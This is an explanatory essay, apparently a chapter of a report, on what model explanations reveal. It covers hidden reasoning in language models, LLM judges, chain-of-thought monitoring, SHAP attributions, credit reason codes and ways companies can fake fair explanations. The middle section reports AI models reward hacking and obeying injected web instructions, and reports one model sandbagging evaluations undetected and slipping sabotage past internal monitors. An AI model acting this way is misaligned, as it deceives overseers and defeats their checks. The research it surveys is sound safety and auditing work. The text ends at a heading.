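Some of a model's computation never appears in the text it writes. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had 13 models answer arithmetic problems with no written reasoning. They then repeated the test with meaningless filler before each answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler was the same for every problem, so it gave no information about any of them. Claude Opus 4.5 still improved from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication.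 Several other models also improved, while some, such as GLM-5, showed no significant gain.

In a further test, the researchers instructed Opus 4.5 to reply "N/A" whenever the correct product was odd. The filler raised its success at this from 33.5% to 44.5%, and the model multiplied as well as before on the remaining problems. A person reading the output would have seen a row of numbers followed by an answer. The researchers don't claim that this would evade a monitor in a realistic case, and the gains are small compared with those from written reasoning. Extra room for calculation doesn't fully explain the benefit, because in one setting another model still benefited when the filler positions could not use information from the question. An auditor therefore can't assume that whatever affected the answer left a trace in the words.

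### Models that judge and explain

Some vendors use a second model to rate the first, as Salesforce does with its session scores, and the second model may also explain its rating. Tapwal and colleagues tested such explanations by asking five small open models which of two summaries of a document was better and why. In the main test, the summaries were paraphrases of each other written by one language model, so neither was better. The researchers then added labels attributing one summary to a language model and the other to older software. They kept the summaries the same, so any effect had to come from the labels.

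When the researchers showed one set of labels and then revealed the opposite set as the truth, the judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases. The explanations also changed substantially when a label did not change the verdict, but new wording alone is not a sign of rationalisation. For three of the five models, at most about a tenth of these explanations leaned towards the label. The share was around 43% for Mistral-7B and between 25% and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B.

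Asking the judges to reason through set criteria before deciding hardly helped. They still changed their verdicts 76% to 82% of the time, and padding one summary with redundant sentences swayed them more than it swayed judges without criteria. A procedure called an "evidence lock" worked much better. The judge first wrote notes on each summary with supporting quotations, could not edit the notes afterwards, and had to base its scores on them alone. Changed verdicts fell to between 5% and 22%. Part of the improvement probably comes from the judges declaring far more ties, since a judge that calls two equivalent summaries equal is less likely to be moved by a label. The study covers only summaries, reports no confidence intervals and uses models much smaller than those behind most business agents.

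The evidence lock could help an auditor even if it doesn't make the model's written reasoning more faithful. If the lending agent had been required to quote its evidence before making a recommendation, its notes might have included "car loan, 9,000 euros, repaid" next to a debt total that still included the car loan. The loan officer could then have caught the error without opening the trace. The notes still wouldn't have shown how much the debts affected the recommendation.

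### When the text carries real information

Chains of thought still have value, and many researchers who know these results want to protect them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper written in part by staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues for protecting them. Monitorability is how well a person or software reading a chain of thought can detect what the model is doing, especially when it misbehaves.

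Korbak and colleagues base their main argument on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A Transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, in order. A late layer can't send its result directly back to an earlier one, so the model has to write something down and then read it again from the first layer. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers can carry out must therefore pass through the text, much as most people need paper for long multiplication. People can normally read these notes because models learn from human writing. Models also tend to think out loud when they don't have to, but Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency less dependable.

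This distinction weakens the conclusions from hint tests. Korbak and colleagues object that such tests mostly use simple questions and don't separate what a model must write from what it merely tends to write. A low reveal rate on questions a model could answer without written reasoning is weak evidence about its written reasoning on a hard problem. The DeepSeek-R1 results fit this argument well, but the GPT-OSS results fit it less well.

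Chains of thought have also exposed misbehaviour. Models have written "Let's hack" while exploiting flaws in their training tasks, and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" while obeying instructions planted in a web page. According to Korbak and colleagues, monitors that read such text can catch more misbehaviour than monitors that see only the model's actions.

If the lending agent's chain of thought contained "gap in employment, probably maternity leave, higher risk", the auditor would have an excellent reason to investigate. If it didn't, she could conclude very little, because Korbak and colleagues warn that a chain of thought can look harmless while the harmful reasoning happens in the model's internal computation. Their argument for monitoring is strongest for elaborate schemes that need a lot of planning, whereas turning down a loan for a bad reason requires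 very little planning. Monitoring also works best on the raw text, which OpenAI and Anthropic can read but the bank can't.

The raw text may be getting less informative too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that monitorability is lower than it was for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage tasks past the company's internal monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's model card, which calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths. An earlier OpenAI article, *Reasoning models struggle to control their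 chains of thought, and that's good*, had described models' limited control over their written reasoning as reassuring.

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide what it was doing, an instruction a lending agent would not normally have. OpenAI also found no evidence of secret messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and it reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Even so, OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond examining the chain of thought.

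Changes to the Transformer could undermine the argument based on its design. Astra reportedly uses a "looped" Transformer, which sends intermediate results through the same layers several times before producing the next word, so more steps can happen without any text. Safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning steps at all, though they were not necessarily worried about Astra's own reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

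### The half page about the loan

The agent's half-page explanation is a rationale, the kind of text least directly connected to the model's computation. The trace might add a sentence or two about why the agent searched for debts. With a recent model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the trace would include a reasoning summary only if the product's vendor had requested one.

Written reasoning also seems least informative for decisions like this one. A current language model can probably divide 21,400 euros of debt by an income of 40,000 and form a view without writing anything down. But it may need written steps to add up a year of bank statements, and an auditor who had those steps could check the sum line by line.

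The score is the most obvious possible cause that the agent didn't mention. The prompt included the figure of 583, which may have influenced the agent as a planted hint would, but the agent gave only debt and employment as reasons in its half page. The bank could test this by running the prompt 50 times with the real score and 50 times with the score changed to 660, keeping everything else the same. If the agent recommended refusal in 48 runs with the real score and in 9 with the altered one, the score was behind most of the refusals. A half page that omits the score would then be unfaithful, even if its two reasons are sensible. A second comparison, with her debts corrected to 12,400 euros, would show whether the wrong total mattered. Both tests need the same model and instructions that the agent used on the day, and they can detect only the influences that somebody thinks to vary.

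An auditor can go through the model's half-page explanation sentence by sentence. "Existing debts total 21,400 euros" and "She has been in her current job for eight months" are statements about the file. The trace shows that the first is wrong, and the auditor can check the second against the employment letter. "Refusal is recommended mainly because of high existing debt" is a statement about the model, and no document in the file can confirm it. The bank's letter to the applicant consists of statements of this last kind.

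## What do lists of important factors say about a decision?

Besides the agent's half page, the loan officer has the bar chart, which shows that existing debt lowered the applicant's score by 48 points and her short time in the job lowered it by 21. Software calculated these figures by running the scoring model on many altered inputs, so they depend on what the model does, and anyone with the same model, data and settings can repeat the calculation. In that respect the chart is better evidence than the half page. But very different models can produce the same chart, which limits what an auditor can conclude from it.

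### Products that calculate factors

Amazon and Google both offer cloud services that do this kind of calculation, known as feature attribution. According to AWS's *Feature Attributions that Use Shapley Values*, Amazon SageMaker Clarify uses Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model because it needs only the model's outputs. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* describes three methods. Google recommends sampled Shapley for models that include decision trees and integrated gradients for neural networks. Integrated gradients adds up how sensitive the output is to each input as the inputs change from a reference case to the actual one. The third method, XRAI, adapts integrated gradients to regions of an image.

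Both companies are winding these services down. According to AWS's *Clarify availability change*, Clarify closed to new customers on 30 July 2026. Google Cloud stopped adding features to Vertex Explainable AI in March 2026 and will switch it off on 16 March 2027. Both companies point customers to the free SHAP library, which Clarify already used internally. Banks that want a factor chart will therefore increasingly run the calculation in their own code, and auditors will need that code and its settings as well as the chart. AWS suggests that existing Clarify customers keep their file of SHAP values for individual cases if they need it for a regulatory audit trail.

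### How SHAP divides a score

SHAP measures how much the model's average output changes when an input is set to the applicant's actual value. This change depends on which other inputs have already been set, so SHAP averages it over every possible order of setting the inputs.

Let v(S) be the model's average output when the inputs in a set S have the applicant's values and all the others vary as they do in the bank's data. With d inputs in total, the share of input j is:

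φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. The shares always add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. If the bank's average score is 640, the applicant's shares must total 583 − 640 = −57. They could be −48 for debt, −21 for her time in the job, and +12 for everything else.

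Every additional input doubles the number of sets. A model with 50 inputs has about 1.1 quadrillion of them, so the software has to approximate the attributions. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* warns that attributions "could change dramatically" when a customer increases the precision of the approximation.

### Two models with the same chart

Suppose a lender looks at two yes/no risk factors, high debt and a short time in the job. Each factor is present in half of all applicants, independently of the other. A model gives each applicant refusal points, and the lender refuses anyone with 15 or more. Model A gives 10 points for each factor present. Model B gives 20 points to applicants with both factors or neither, and 0 to those with only one.

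| Applicant | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both factors | 20, refused | 20, refused |
| High debt only | 10, approved | 0, approved |
| Short time in job only | 10, approved | 0, approved |
| Neither factor | 0, approved | 20, refused |

The average is 10 points in both models. An applicant with both factors gets 20, so SHAP divides the 10-point difference between the two factors. The factors can be added in two orders, each with a weight of one half.

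In Model A, fixing high debt first raises the average from 10 to 15, and fixing it after the short time in the job raises the average from 15 to 20. Both increases are 5, so debt gets their mean, 5. In Model B, fixing high debt first leaves the average at 10, because the other factor matches it half the time. Fixing it second raises the average from 10 to 20. Debt gets the mean of 0 and 10, which is again 5. By the same arithmetic, the short time in the job also gets 5 in both models.

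The charts are identical and both are correct. But if the applicant pays off her debts and stays in her job for several years, Model A gives her 0 points and approves her, while Model B gives her 20 and refuses her.

No lender would design Model B on purpose, but a trained model could do something similar if it treated people with no debts as people without a credit record. Interactions between inputs are also a main reason to use a complex model.

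The two SHAP values leave the question open because they give only two equations for three unknowns: the average for everyone, the average for people with high debt, and the average for people with a short time in the job. The values fix the overall average at 10 and force the other two averages to be equal, but any equal pair satisfies the equations. Both are 15 in Model A and 10 in Model B. Ten inputs would give ten equations and 1,023 unknowns, following the count in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025).

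### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues asked when explanations in general give an observer new information about a model. They assume that she already knows which class of models it belongs to, which might be all decision trees with at most three levels. A decision tree is a sequence of yes/no questions that ends in a "leaf" holding the prediction. Once she knows the applicant's score, she can discard every model in the class that would have given a different one. The explanation then lets her discard every remaining model that would have come with a different explanation.

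An explanation that excludes only a few freak models hardly helps, so Günther and colleagues measure how flexible the remaining models are. Their measure, Rademacher complexity, comes from learning theory. Take n random cases, give each a label of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the model in the set whose outputs f(x) best match the labels σ. The complexity is the average quality of that best match:

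Rₙ = average of the maximum over f of (1/n) × Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ)

If the remaining models can match any labeling of the n cases, the observer has learned nothing about how the real model treats those cases. An explanation is *informative* if the complexity of the remaining models is strictly lower with the explanation than with the prediction alone. Repeating the prediction as its own explanation is perfectly faithful but fails this test. A plausible story made up without looking at the model also fails it.

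For decision trees with no limit on depth, SHAP fails too, whatever the tree and whoever the applicant. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for people, real or hypothetical, who share at least one exact value with her, such as an income of exactly 40,000 euros.
2. If the inputs are finely graded numbers, a random sample of other people will contain practically nobody who shares an exact value with her.
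3. A tree of unlimited depth can give each person in the sample a tiny leaf with any output. The leaves can be small enough to avoid all of her values and barely affect the average.
4. For any pattern of decisions about those people, there is therefore a tree that produces it and still gives the applicant the same score and the same SHAP values.

Limiting the tree's depth changes this, because a tree with three levels has at most eight leaves. If fitting the sample takes all eight, none is left to adjust the tree's overall average. The SHAP values determine that average, so they rule out some patterns of decisions.

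An explanation can also be informative if it comes with a guarantee about all cases close to the applicant's. The developer might attest that explanations change only slowly within a stated distance of her case. Günther and colleagues prove that this makes an explanation informative when the explanation is a gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes with each input, and the model's steepness is limited. They do not prove it for SHAP. A counterfactual explanation is informative if it comes with a guarantee that nobody closer to the applicant gets a different decision. Practical software searches for a nearby case with a different outcome but does not guarantee that it is the closest one.

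Günther and colleagues conclude that an observer can deduce nothing tangible from current explanations of this type without an assurance of simplicity or local stability. They find it hard to imagine such explanations being appropriate for auditing.

That conclusion is probably too sweeping for an ordinary credit model, because the class of all trees includes absurd ones that no training procedure would produce, and an auditor usually knows more about the model than that it is a tree. But knowing a limit on depth can help very little. A model that adds up 500 trees of six levels each is equivalent to one tree with at most 3,000 levels. The positive result covers a tree of that depth, but the proof needs a sample of at least 2 to the power of 3,000 cases. The theorem establishes only whether there is any information, and Günther and colleagues leave measuring how much to future work. In the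 meantime, an auditor can ask the vendor how many trees the model has, how deep they are, and which inputs can interact.

One objection is that an explanation is meant to account for one decision, not reveal the whole model. Günther and colleagues reply that the methods themselves calculate their numbers by running the model on other inputs. The applicant's question also goes beyond her actual case, since she wants to know what would have happened if her debts had been lower.

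In the two-factor example, a second explanation can help because there are only four kinds of applicant. An applicant with neither factor gets −5 and −5 under Model A and +5 and +5 under Model B, so that applicant's chart shows which model the lender uses. But Günther and colleagues argue that with many numerical inputs and an unrestricted class of models, any number of uninformative explanations remains uninformative. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many queries an outside auditor, or a group of users, needs to check whether a pool of decisions and their explanations is consistent.

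*Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain* (2026) measures an explanation's length by counting everything someone needs to apply and check it, including the rule for which cases it covers and the corrections where it is wrong. Measured this way, an exact and verifiable explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest program that behaves like the model. A chart with five bars looks so simple partly because it leaves out the rule and the corrections.

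### Exact values for additive models

SHAP is exact for additive models, which calculate a separate contribution for each input and add them up. In Model A, which is additive, high debt contributes 10 points and debt contributes 5 on average, so the SHAP value of high debt is 5. If the lender discloses that its model is additive, the applicant can rule out Model B, and her chart becomes much more useful.

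It still covers only her own values. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP remains uninformative for additive models if each factor's contribution can change by any amount between nearby values. Debts of 12,400 euros could lower her score by 48 points, while debts of 12,300 euros lower it by 5. To rule that out, she would need the curve that shows the points for every level of debt. A company that has chosen an additive model can publish those curves, and users can read them without SHAP.

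### The choice of baseline

SHAP explains a prediction by comparing the applicant with a hypothetical case, which the person who sets up the software can choose. AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability* calls this case the baseline and tells customers to expect different baselines to produce different explanations of the same prediction. To treat an input as absent, AWS's Clarify tool replaces the applicant's value with the baseline's. If the customer doesn't choose a baseline, Clarify calculates one by clustering the data.

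If we compare the applicant who has both risk factors with a person who has neither, each factor gets 10 points in Model A instead of 5. In Model B, the person with neither factor also has 20 points, so there is no difference to divide between the factors. Adding high debt first lowers the points from 20 to 0, adding it second raises them from 0 to 20, and the mean is zero. The chart would show that neither factor mattered to the applicant's refusal, even though removing either one would have got her approved.

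Google Cloud warns that attributions may change significantly with the baseline, but it also claims that an attribution shows whether the model uses an input. Model B is a counterexample, since it uses both inputs and both get an attribution of zero.

The choice of baseline matters even more when checking for discrimination. AWS suggests that customers who want to focus on particular factors can give the baseline the applicant's own demographic attributes. An input with the same value for the applicant and the baseline always gets zero. If the bank's baseline copied the applicant's age, the chart would show zero for age even if a person ten years younger would have scored 60 points more. This setting is sensible for advising her on what she could change, but it makes the chart useless for checking whether the model penalises age.

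### Inputs that go together

Replacing inputs one at a time also creates unrealistic profiles, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and the model's outputs for these profiles affect the charts for real people.

Günther and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs that are always equal. In the lending example, suppose that every applicant has either both high debt and a short time in the job or neither. A new model, Model C, gives 20 points for high debt and ignores time in the job. Models A and C then give every applicant the same score. Yet for an applicant with both factors, SHAP assigns 5 points to high debt and 5 to short time in the job under Model A, but 10 and 0 under Model C. The difference comes entirely from the models' outputs for people with exactly one factor, who never apply.

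These figures come from *interventional* SHAP, which varies the remaining inputs independently of the fixed ones. *Observational* SHAP fills in the remaining inputs from people who share the fixed values. It gives 5 and 5 for both models, so half the credit in Model C goes to a factor that the model never uses. An auditor who wants to know which inputs the formula uses will prefer the interventional version. According to Günther and colleagues, most people also use that version in practice, mainly because it is easier to estimate. But it makes the chart depend on outputs for people who don't exist, which a dishonest company could exploit.

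### Methods that disagree

Other attribution methods ask slightly different questions. One of the simplest, occlusion, removes a single factor and records how far the output changes. For the applicant with both factors, in the original example where the factors are independent, the results are as follows:

| Calculation | Model A: debt, job | Model B: debt, job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP, compared with the average | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
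| SHAP, compared with a person who has neither factor | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Occlusion | 10, 10 | 20, 20 |

There is no mistake anywhere in this table, and under Model B the figure for high debt is 5, 0 or 20.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) showed why such differences arise. It found that eight popular methods, including Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and LIME, all approximate the model with a simpler function near the case being explained. They differ in what counts as "near" and in how they measure the approximation's error.

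*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues on technical, legal and philosophical grounds against using these methods to meet legal duties to explain. Günther and colleagues cite that paper and another from 2022, by Krishna and colleagues, for the finding that different methods tend to give widely different results. It therefore matters who picks the method when the parties have opposing interests, as a bank and a refused applicant do.

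An applicant would want an explanation to point to a change that would improve her outcome, and she would not want it to change abruptly when her data changes slightly. Fokkema et al. (2023) prove that no single attribution method can in general meet both demands. For example, a lender might approve loans below 10,000 euros under a small-loan scheme and loans above 20,000 euros against security, and refuse everything in between. Somebody who asks for 14,900 euros should ask for less and somebody who asks for 15,100 should ask for more, so helpful advice has to change abruptly somewhere between two nearly identical applicants. Fokkema et al. suggest that a method could return several explanations at once, which here would mean telling both applicants about both routes.

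An auditor who can rerun the model with lower debts avoids these choices, because the new score depends on no baseline and no averaging.

### What developers can do with attributions

The people who build models can make better use of attributions than auditors or applicants can. AWS's *Model Explainability* describes Clarify's tools as helping modellers, developers and "other internal stakeholders". Google Cloud claims that attributions can reveal data problems that standard evaluation would usually miss.

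Lists of important factors can plausibly help developers find faults in a model. Suppose a developer at a bank averages the SHAP values of 10,000 loan applications and finds the application number among the top three inputs. Application numbers rise over time, and recent borrowers have had less time to default, so the model has learned to associate high numbers with a lower risk of default. This pattern would raise the model's accuracy on test data from the same period. The developer removes the field, retrains the model and compares the results.

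In this story, the developer gets a lead from the attribution and confirms it by retraining the model. If the lead had been false, she would have lost an afternoon. A loan officer who relies on the chart for one applicant has no similar way to check it. Google adds that attributions don't always show whether the model or its training data is at fault, and says on its limitations page that customers can't tell from attributions alone whether a model is fair. The result of Günther and colleagues also applies to honest developers, because the proof doesn't assume that anyone is cheating.

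### From scores to reason codes

Refused applicants get reason codes such as "existing debt too high" and rarely see a bar chart. FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit score, publishes a long list of these codes. Xactus' *FICO® Score U.S. Reason Codes and Exclusion Codes* (2025) includes "Number of accounts with delinquency" (code 18) and "No recent revolving balances" (code 24). The same number can mean different things depending on which credit bureau supplied the data. In the list published by FICO (2013), code 03 at some bureaus means that a person has too few bank accounts of a certain type, while at another it means that her loan balances are too high compared with the original loan amounts.

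Traditional credit scores come from a scorecard, a table that awards points for each item. The consumer explainer *Credit Score Reason Codes* says that items are ranked by points lost, largest first, where the loss is the maximum available for an item minus the points the person received. myFICO's *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?* adds that a FICO score normally comes with the top four factors, plus a fifth if recent credit applications lowered the score but were not among those four.

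Suppose the bank's scoring model is such a scorecard, with these invented figures:

| Item | Maximum | Average applicant | This applicant | Below maximum | Compared with average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing debt | 180 | 140 | 92 | 88 | −48 |
| Time in current job | 90 | 61 | 40 | 50 | −21 |
| Length of credit history | 200 | 120 | 125 | 75 | +5 |
| Payment history | 340 | 319 | 326 | 14 | +7 |
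| Total | 810 | 640 | 583 | 227 | −57 |

The last column matches the officer's chart because SHAP is exact for an additive model like a scorecard. Her two problems are debt and her time in the job when she is compared with the average applicant. The traditional calculation compares her with the maximum instead, which makes the length of her credit history the second reason, even though hers is slightly better than average. The bank could print either pair of reasons, and its arithmetic would be correct.

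Because the traditional method counts points short of the maximum, people with excellent credit get negative reasons too. VantageScore's *You may receive negative reason codes, even with a high credit score* explains that the company's models always return codes unless the score is perfect. A code therefore marks an item on which a person lost points, whether or not a lender refused them. One event can also produce several codes. In myFICO's example, a missed payment may produce separate codes for how recent it was, how serious it was and how many accounts it affected.

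A complex model has no table of points, so the company has to rank the factors another way. It can calculate SHAP values, keep the ones that lowered the score, sort them, and look up a phrase for each. It also has to decide which inputs to group together. If three inputs measure debt and each lowers the applicant's score by 16 points, her time in the job ranks first with a 21-point reduction, unless the company groups the three under "existing debt too high", which puts debt first with 48.

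The phrases then leave out the numbers. From the scorecard, the applicant could see that she missed the cut-off of 620 by 37 points. An average level of debt would have raised her score to 631, enough for approval, while an average time in the job would have raised it only to 604. She can't tell from a letter that lists "existing debt too high" and "time in current job too short" that only one of these improvements would have been enough.

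## Can a company's explanation hide what drives its decisions?

The bank can change the second reason in the applicant's refusal letter by comparing her with the maximum score instead of the average applicant. It also chooses the software that calculates the reasons, the settings, and how much of this to disclose. If she contests the refusal, her main evidence comes from the bank.

Bordt and colleagues call a context adversarial when the people who give and receive an explanation have opposing interests. A bank that expects a complaint, for example, has reason to prefer an explanation that nobody can contest, whereas a developer debugging her own model wants the most informative one she can get. Long relationships soften this conflict because false explanations erode trust over time, but a bank and an applicant it refuses a loan may deal with each other only once.

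The bank can influence an explanation through the method, its settings, the reference data and the exact shape of the model. Bordt and colleagues measured how much explanations can vary, using German Credit, a public dataset with 20 facts about each borrower. For every borrower, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations of a single model's decision. When they compared two models that made the same decision about a typical borrower, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the first model worked for the second, so the bank's choice of model also affects which explanations are available.

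### Models that recognise a test

SHAP and LIME, another feature attribution method, both run the model on altered copies of a person's data, and many of these copies describe people who could not exist. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a company could exploit this. They combined a discriminating model f, a harmless model ψ, and a detector that separates real profiles from artificial ones:

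e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real person, and ψ(x) otherwise

Real people get the discriminating decision. The explanation software mostly sends artificial profiles, so it mostly describes the harmless model.

The discriminating models were deliberately extreme. One used only race to predict which of 6,172 defendants in Florida were at high risk of reoffending. Another rated the borrowers in the German Credit dataset by gender alone, and a third rated 1,994 US communities by their racial make-up. The table shows how often the attack moved race or gender out of first place in the explanation when the harmless model used a single feature.

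| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | Real decisions that stayed the same in the SHAP attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The attack on SHAP changed up to a quarter of the decisions because its detector misclassified some real people as artificial profiles and sent them to the harmless model. The attack on LIME changed none. An attack built for LIME failed against SHAP, so an auditor who uses a method the company did not expect has some protection.

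This kind of manipulation works only on someone who relies on the explanations. The combined model still treats real people differently by race or gender, and a simple comparison of decisions between the groups would reveal that. Bordt and colleagues also think a code review could in principle uncover an explicit attack like this one.

### A fairer stand-in

A company can also explain a complex model with a simpler one that imitates it. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use the word in their title for promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values such as fairness. They wrote a program that searches for short lists of if-then rules and scores each list on three things:

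score = (1 − β) × disagreement with the real model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Lower scores are better, and β sets how much fairness counts. Unfairness here is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. The program produces dozens of lists, and a dishonest company could show the auditor whichever suits it.

The real model used census data about 32,561 Americans to predict who earned more than 50,000 dollars, and its predictions had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The best stand-in had a gap of 5.8 points and agreed with the real model in 90.8% of cases. On data about reoffending, the gap fell from 17 points in the real model to 8 in the stand-in, but the two agreed in only 74.8% of cases, which should make an auditor suspicious.

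Even when a stand-in agrees with the real model in more than 90% of cases, the few cases where they differ can contain most of the unfairness. Suppose the bank's real model approves 250 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 women, a gap of 13 points. A stand-in rejects 50 of the approved men, approves 20 more women, and makes the same decision in every other case. Its gap is 6 points, and it agrees with the real model in 1,930 of 2,000 cases, or 96.5%.

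Explaining one decision at a time gave even more freedom. Aïvodji and colleagues took 2,634 women with an unfavourable prediction and searched for a separate rule list for each. At the highest fairness setting, they found a list for every woman that reproduced her result and showed no gap among people similar to her. The lists written for a whole group of complainants, however, tended to fit people outside the group slightly less well, so an explanation could start to fail as more people joined the complaint.

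### What one applicant can verify

A rejected applicant can see neither the model nor the decisions it made about other people. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares her to someone turned away by a nightclub bouncer. A bouncer who rejects people for their skin colour will give another reason, and the person at the door can't tell that it isn't the real one.

A company can use software to hide discrimination systematically. It first makes a discriminatory decision about an applicant. It then builds a second model that doesn't discriminate but gives her the same decision, and explains that model instead. If she checks whether the explanation matches her data and the decision, it will pass. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that no one can detect this from a single explanation.

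There are also many suitable harmless models. Each yes/no model that ignores the forbidden facts has an opposite that also ignores them and gives the reverse answer for every applicant. Exactly one model in each pair gives the decision the company needs for a given applicant, so half of all harmless models would do.

The deception leaves contradictions. If the bank tells a 62-year-old that it refused her because of debts of 12,000 euros, but lends to a 49-year-old with identical finances, then debt was not the real reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such people an incoherent pair.

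To see how hard it is to find one, they trained 30 neural networks on German Credit and gave real borrowers other borrowers' values for employment, age, sex and marital status, and foreign status. Changing all of these together altered 4.25% of the decisions, and changing only sex and marital status altered 0.27%. By their calculation, someone who wanted 99% confidence that no discrimination was present would have to test 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second. (A plain calculation from the average rates gives about 106 and 1,700.)

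No applicant can submit 160 loan applications, and a company can block anyone who tries. But the low rates also reflect how little these networks depended on the forbidden facts. A lender that relied heavily on an applicant's sex would produce contradictions after far fewer applications.

### Choosing among true explanations

A company can mislead people without a special model by generating several correct explanations and showing the most convenient one. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) give a fictional example in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. Bob's loan model uses income, gender and years worked, and it rejects Alice. Bob tells her that she would have been accepted with up to 10,000 more in income and two more years of work. This is true, and two years later she reapplies and gets the loan. But the model would also have accepted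 her at once if she had been a man. That explanation changes only one fact, and Bob had said that he prefers explanations with fewer changes, but it would have shown that the decision depended on gender.

The formal definition starts with everything that the company's models F and explanation methods A can produce for an applicant x:

E(x) = { explanation from method a for model f : f in F, a in A }

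A function u(x, e) scores each explanation e in this set, for example by how few facts it changes. Sorting by score, with a fixed rule for ties, gives every explanation a rank. An explanation is cherry-picked if its rank is greater than 1, which means a better one existed by the company's own standard.

Neither gender nor motive is part of this definition. A bank that skips the top explanation because the applicant can't act on it would also be cherry-picking, unless it had included that preference in its scoring beforehand. Whether a choice counts as cherry-picking therefore depends on which standard the company really used, and the company can pick a standard after seeing the explanations. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance".

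Two explanations from one of their examples show how it works. The applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job:

| | Applicant | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income (euros) | 25,000 | 28,000 | 26,000 |
| Gender | Female | Male | Female |
| Employment | Temporary | Temporary | Permanent |
| Age | 30 | 30 | 31 |
| Facts changed | | 2 | 3 |
| Distance | | 1.044 | 1.025 |

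If the company picks the explanation that changes the fewest facts, it picks Explanation 1. If it picks the one with the smallest distance instead, it converts each change to a scale from 0 to 1, squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root. A change of gender or employment counts as 1. The candidates' incomes span 10,000 euros and their ages span five years, so a change of 1,000 euros counts as 0.1 and a change of one year as 0.2. Explanation 2 then has a distance of √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025, which is narrowly the smallest, so the company can give that explanation without mentioning gender.

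Distance is a standard, respected measure, so the switch is hard to criticise. It is also sensitive to details that few auditors would question. The age range is five years only because two rejected candidate explanations, not shown in the table, have an age of 35. Without them, one year would count as 0.5, the distance of Explanation 2 would rise to 1.12, and Explanation 1 would rank first again.

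### What auditors can detect

How much an auditor can find out depends on her access to the procedure, and Hinns and colleagues distinguish three levels.

With *full procedural access*, an auditor has the code, models, settings, scoring rule and random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Hinns and colleagues simulated this with census data and DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, which are changes to a person's data that would change the model's decision. Their imaginary company ran DiCE with ten seeds for each person and avoided explanations that changed sex, marital status or family relationship. When the company claimed to choose the closest explanation, the auditor could rerun the code and see that it often had not. When it claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes, she found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but after checking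 100 she found eight that contradicted the claim.

Many explanations tie on the number of changes, so the company could usually find an innocent one with an equal score. At a rate of 8%, a random sample of ten cases would miss the selection about 43% of the time, and the auditor would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of catching it. But a larger sample doesn't help if the company discloses a scoring rule that fits its selections. Rerunning the code shows only that the stated procedure can produce the explanations, and the company may have tried twenty other procedures without disclosing them.

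An auditor with *partial procedural access* is missing something, such as the seeds or the model itself, and might look instead for explanations that are suspiciously poor. Hinns and colleagues tested this with 100 comparisons between DiCE runs that could change any fact and runs that could not change the sensitive ones, each averaged over 500 people. In 25 of them, the restricted runs changed fewer facts, because DiCE stops at the first counterfactual it finds and a smaller search area sometimes leads it to a better one. Differences between seeds were often larger than the effect of the restriction, so the manipulated explanations looked like ordinary variation.

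With *explanation-only access*, a group of applicants or a journalist sees only the explanations. Detection is practically impossible, because any explanation could be the best one under some model, method and scoring rule. An exception is when the company has said that its model is simple. Suppose it claims to use a linear model, in which extra income either always helps or always hurts. If it tells a woman that she needs to earn more than 50,000 euros and a man that he needs to earn less, at least one of its statements is false.

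These experiments may overstate the problem for more careful software. DiCE's random search gives very different results from run to run. If a program always searched for the best counterfactual, a company would have less room to choose among explanations by changing the random seed, though it could still choose the scoring rule.

### Possibility and practice

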